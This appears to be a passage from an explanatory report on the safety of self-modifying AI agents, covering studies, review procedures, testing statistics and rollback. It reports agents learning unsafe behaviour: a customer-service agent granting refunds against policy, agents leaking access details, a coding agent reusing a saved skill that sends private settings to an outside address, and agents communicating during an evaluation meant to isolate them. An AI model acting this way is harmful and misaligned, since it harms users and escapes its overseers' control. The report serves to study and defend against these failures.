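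Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent of this kind for 100 rounds, using the model Qwen2.5-72B, and gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50, then suddenly became unsafe by round 60. In the logs between those two checks, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The exact timing is uncertain because each check had only ten questions, but a single bad memory seems to have been enough to cause the change.

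A better rating system might not help, since the customers were satisfied. The shop needs a second measure that doesn't depend on the agent's ratings, such as the share of refunds that comply with the policy. It could also use ordinary code in the payment system to block any refund outside the policy unless a person approves it. This works whatever the agent has learned, but only for harms the developer has anticipated.

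### Tests on newer models

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5 as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. The agent first did ordinary tasks with feedback, and could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or skills. The researchers then froze the agent and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. An identical agent without self-modification did the same tasks.

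The self-modifying agents completed more of the later tasks in all but one comparison. They also failed safety tests that their unmodified counterparts passed. For example, an agent that had learned to be thorough in one setting gave a recipient in another setting access details they didn't need.

These failures exist in 2026 models, but the study can't show how common they are. An automated search rewrote each task up to five times, looking for cases where the modified agent failed and its twin did not. This is a reasonable way to find faults, but selecting cases this way partly explains the twins' perfect record. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own.

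In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed unsafe skills from one task to the next. In their example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends the project's private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. Much later, in a new session, a user asks only for the standard setup. The agent loads the saved skill and sends the private settings again. Without the skill, it handles the same request safely.

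One study tested Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw with several methods of learning skills, for a total of 21 combinations. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm again on harmless tasks in a new session. Learning raised success on ordinary tasks in 15 combinations but raised harm on malicious tasks in 17, so a developer who compared only success rates would have missed the increase in harm.

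These numbers come from a deliberately hostile environment, in which nine of the 21 tasks in each series were malicious. All four agents also ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7. An agent that serves only honest colleagues should pick up far fewer unsafe skills. The study is more informative about defences. Mao and colleagues added a critic that removes unsafe steps when the agent saves a skill, and made the harness factor in a skill's risk before loading it. Harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks, or from about 16 tasks to 3 in a set of 75. Success on ordinary tasks during learning changed by no more than 0.4 points.

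Safety can decline even when an agent learns only from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household stored experiences only from such tasks, yet they became more willing early on to carry out harmful requests, and none returned to its original level. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), unsafe behaviour fell substantially when the researchers removed the accumulated memory, which is good evidence that the memory had caused much of it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has since adopted Shao and colleagues' measure for its own memory tests.

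So the effect does not seem to be limited to 2025 models. Nobody has good measurements of how often it happens to agents in ordinary use, where most tasks are harmless and nobody is searching for failures.

### Who proposes a change, and who grades it

Developers can't prevent every bad change, but they can decide who must approve a change before it takes effect. Three companies describe their procedures for this in enough detail to compare, but each is writing about its own products, and none reports how often its procedure lets a harmful change through.

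| | Google's agent-quality procedure | Warp's self-improving agents | Hermes Agent, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | A coding agent, an optimizer or the developer | An agent that reviews recent corrections each day or week | The agent, during a task or in a later review |
| Who grades it? | A separate evaluation service | The people who review it | Nobody |
| Who approves it? | The developer | A member of the team | Nobody |
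| How can people undo it? | Presumably through the project's version control | Return to an earlier version in the repository | Undo one edit from a log, or restore a snapshot |

*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes Google's procedure, in which a coding agent tests another agent, studies its failures and suggests a fix. Google's evaluation service then scores the result, because an optimizer that grades itself learns to game the metric. Google sells this service, so it has a commercial reason to recommend separate scoring, but the reason it gives is sound.

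One example is a travel agent that sometimes ignored a customer's change of plan. In one conversation, the agent ignored a new hotel request but still scored 0.80 from a general grader because it met the other four criteria. A custom measure that counted only ignored changes gave a clearer result, with the rate falling from 21% to 5% after the fix. The same problem would arise with safety, since a good average can hide one serious violation.

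The fix and its test are not fully separate, because the coding agent that proposes the fix also chose the measures used to judge it and wrote the custom one. The developer approved the plan, but may not have noticed a missing criterion. The improvement from 21% to 5% is also uncertain. Four changes were ignored before the fix, which implies about 19 relevant cases, so 5% is about one case. Two equally good versions would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

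Warp, which sells a platform for running coding agents, has people grade the agent's work. In *Build a self-improving agent*, one agent sorts bug reports, and people correct its labels. Once a week, a second agent reads the corrections, looks for a general principle behind them and proposes an edit to the first agent's skill. A person then merges or rejects the edit like any other code change. Lloyd, in *How to build a self-improvement loop for your Skills*, describes a daily version and suggests using an automatic grader where the goal is clear.

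Warp uses the same approach for Buzz, an agent that drafts replies to public comments about the company. According to Warp's *Agents Need Feedback Loops, Not Perfect Prompts*, Buzz at first turned every correction into a narrow rule, such as never mentioning prices in the first sentence, until the team taught it to look for the underlying principle. People still write every reply that Warp posts, so a bad skill mostly wastes their time. Anthropic's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* also promotes the pattern, but Anthropic supplies the model and benefits from its use.

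Nous Research's Hermes Agent has much more freedom. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, it writes and edits skills without approval unless the user turns on a setting that holds every change for review. The user can then see exactly which lines would change and accept or reject each change. A style checker comments on new skills but never blocks them. Hermes's built-in skill review was among the 21 combinations that saved unsafe skills in Mao and colleagues' tests.

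Nous Research's *Curator* explains that the background review can also rewrite skills that a person wrote, including ones the user has pinned, because pinning only prevents deletion. The review could therefore change a refund policy that a shop owner wrote as a skill and pinned, even though the owner might reasonably expect it to stay as it is.

Hermes has the most detailed method of undoing changes. A log records who made each edit, and the user can reverse one edit without affecting the others. But an edit still goes through if Hermes fails to log it, and the log drops its oldest entries when it grows too large. The log is useful for repairs, but the agent can still use a bad skill until somebody notices the problem.

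### The cost of detecting a five-point fall

Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of its tasks, and its owner wants to know whether a change has lowered this to 85%. The usual standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of runs needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

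Here 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With 90% and 85%, this gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs of each version. Smaller changes are much harder to detect:

| Change in the rate | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| Success falls from 90% to 80% | 200 |
| Success falls from 90% to 85% | 680 |
| Success falls from 90% to 89% | 14,700 |
| Harmful actions rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |

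With 25 runs of each version, the owner could reliably detect only a fall from 90% to somewhere below 60%. Tests can also miss rare harms. If the agent leaks a customer's data once in a thousand tasks, 680 test runs have about a 50% chance of containing no leak.

Testing an agent that changes daily would take 680 new runs a day, or nearly 250,000 a year, even if its owner reuses the old version's results. At the prices the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers paid, each day's test would cost about $57 on short programming exercises and about $4,000 on SWE-bench. Even if none of the changes made any difference, a year of daily tests would produce about 18 false signals, half of them apparent falls. Each test would also have a 20% chance of missing a real five-point fall.

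The developer can reduce the number of tasks needed by running both versions on the same tasks and counting only those where the results differ. Suppose the new version fails 7.5% of tasks that the old one solved, and solves 2.5% that the old one failed. That is also a five-point fall, but running about 310 tasks is enough to detect it. This method saves the most tasks when each version is consistent, because fewer results then differ by chance. An unreliable agent therefore takes more tasks to check. Testing a week's changes together also reduces the amount of testing, but after a failure the developer has to find out which change was responsible.

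Daily comparisons can miss a slow decline. If an agent's success rate falls by a tenth of a percentage point each day, no practical test will distinguish today's version from yesterday's, but after 50 days the agent has lost five points. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point about safety, calculating that a loss of 1% per generation compounds to about 40% after 50 generations. This illustration assumes that every change does harm and none repairs it. In the declines that researchers have measured, self-trained models became less safe gradually, the refund agent all at once, and the household agents mostly at the start. Developers can check for all three patterns by comparing each new version with a fixed version known to be safe, as well as with the previous version.

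### What staged release and rollback can save

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of real tasks while the old one handles the rest. Suppose the shop's agent has 1,000 conversations a day, and a new version that is five points worse gets 10% of them. Because the old version provides a larger sample, the comparison needs only about 430 conversations from the new one, which takes a little over four days. After five days, the new version has caused about 25 more failures than the old one would have, compared with 250 more if it had handled every conversation.

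That is a real saving, but an agent that changes daily would have produced several more versions before the first had been evaluated. The owner then has to slow the changes down or release them without knowing their effect. The shop also needs to learn which conversations failed, and customers who wrongly receive refunds won't complain. A staged release limits the number of tasks a bad version handles, but not the damage it can do in one of them, such as leaking the whole customer database in a single conversation.

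Rollback restores the agent's files to an earlier state. It can remove the refund memory, but it can't recover the money or make customers forget that the shop gives refunds on request. The agent may also draw the same conclusion again if the five-star conversations stay in the records it learns from. Undoing one edit in Hermes doesn't change any other skills, so any that the agent wrote based on the bad one would remain.

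Rollback works best when the owner has a version known to be safe and the agent's actions can be undone. For deployed agents, Shao and colleagues recommend marking safe versions, testing the rollback procedure in advance, running safety tests before each update takes effect, and requiring a person's approval for high-stakes actions. These precautions are sensible but untested. The October 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* reports that records of rollbacks in deployed systems are still not routine.

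### When agents delegate to other agents

Approving changes is harder when an orchestrator gives work to subagents that also learn. If ten subagents each propose one change a day, someone has to read ten changes a day, and testing all ten to the same standard takes 6,800 runs. Two changes may also be safe separately but not together. After a failure, the developer first has to find the agent that caused it, which is difficult even with complete logs.

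Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three situations according to who can control the agents:

- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can inspect, stop or restore any of them.
- **Several organisations share rules.** Each controls only its own agents, and their interests may conflict.
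- **Agents meet on the open internet.** No central authority governs them.

The checks described above apply to the first situation. If the shop's agent orders stock from a supplier's agent, the shop can restore its own agent after a mistake, but it can't inspect the supplier's agent or cancel an order the supplier has already shipped. The shop needs an agreement with the supplier, such as one that lets either side cancel within an hour. Reid and colleagues present an analytical framework rather than measurements, so their report is more useful for finding missing controls than for estimating risks.

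They also warn that activity among agents can exceed what people have time to check, and that agents' messages may become hard for people to understand. Even within one organisation, developers may not know which agents are in contact. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents communicated with one another during an evaluation that was supposed to isolate them.

### Are changes in text easier to inspect than changes in weights?

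Defenders of self-written skills can argue that an agent has to learn somehow, and that the alternative, further training, produces changes nobody can read. Warp's procedure depends on skills being readable text. Warp keeps them in a repository where people can read each change, see who approved it and restore an earlier version.

Shao and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support. When the refund agent became unsafe, the researchers read its logs and found the conversation that had probably caused the change. When the self-trained models became less safe, there was no such event, and even the training data looked harmless. Restoring a saved copy of the weights also discards everything the model has learned since, whereas a developer can delete one bad text memory and keep the others.

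Monitoring agents' logged reasoning may also help. Das and colleagues found that the modified agents' written reasoning about safety differed from that of their twins, and that a monitor reading it could reduce unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. This depends on models continuing to write reasoning that reflects what they do, and Reid and colleagues caution that some oversight methods rely on features of current models that may not last.

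But a reviewer can read a change and still fail to predict its effect. The harmful workflow in Shao and colleagues' study looked innocuous, and about half of the unsafe tool cases involved a tool with nothing wrong in it. A reviewer at the shop might see the proposed principle "when a customer is upset, resolve the problem generously" and approve it as good service. The reviewer would have to test the agent with an unreasonable refund request to see how it applies the principle.

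Text therefore helps developers more with finding and removing the cause of a failure than with preventing one. It also helps less as the amount of text grows. A team can carefully read one proposed edit a week, but a person who has to approve dozens a day will probably start accepting them unread, and the agent can then change itself almost as freely as it could without the approval step.
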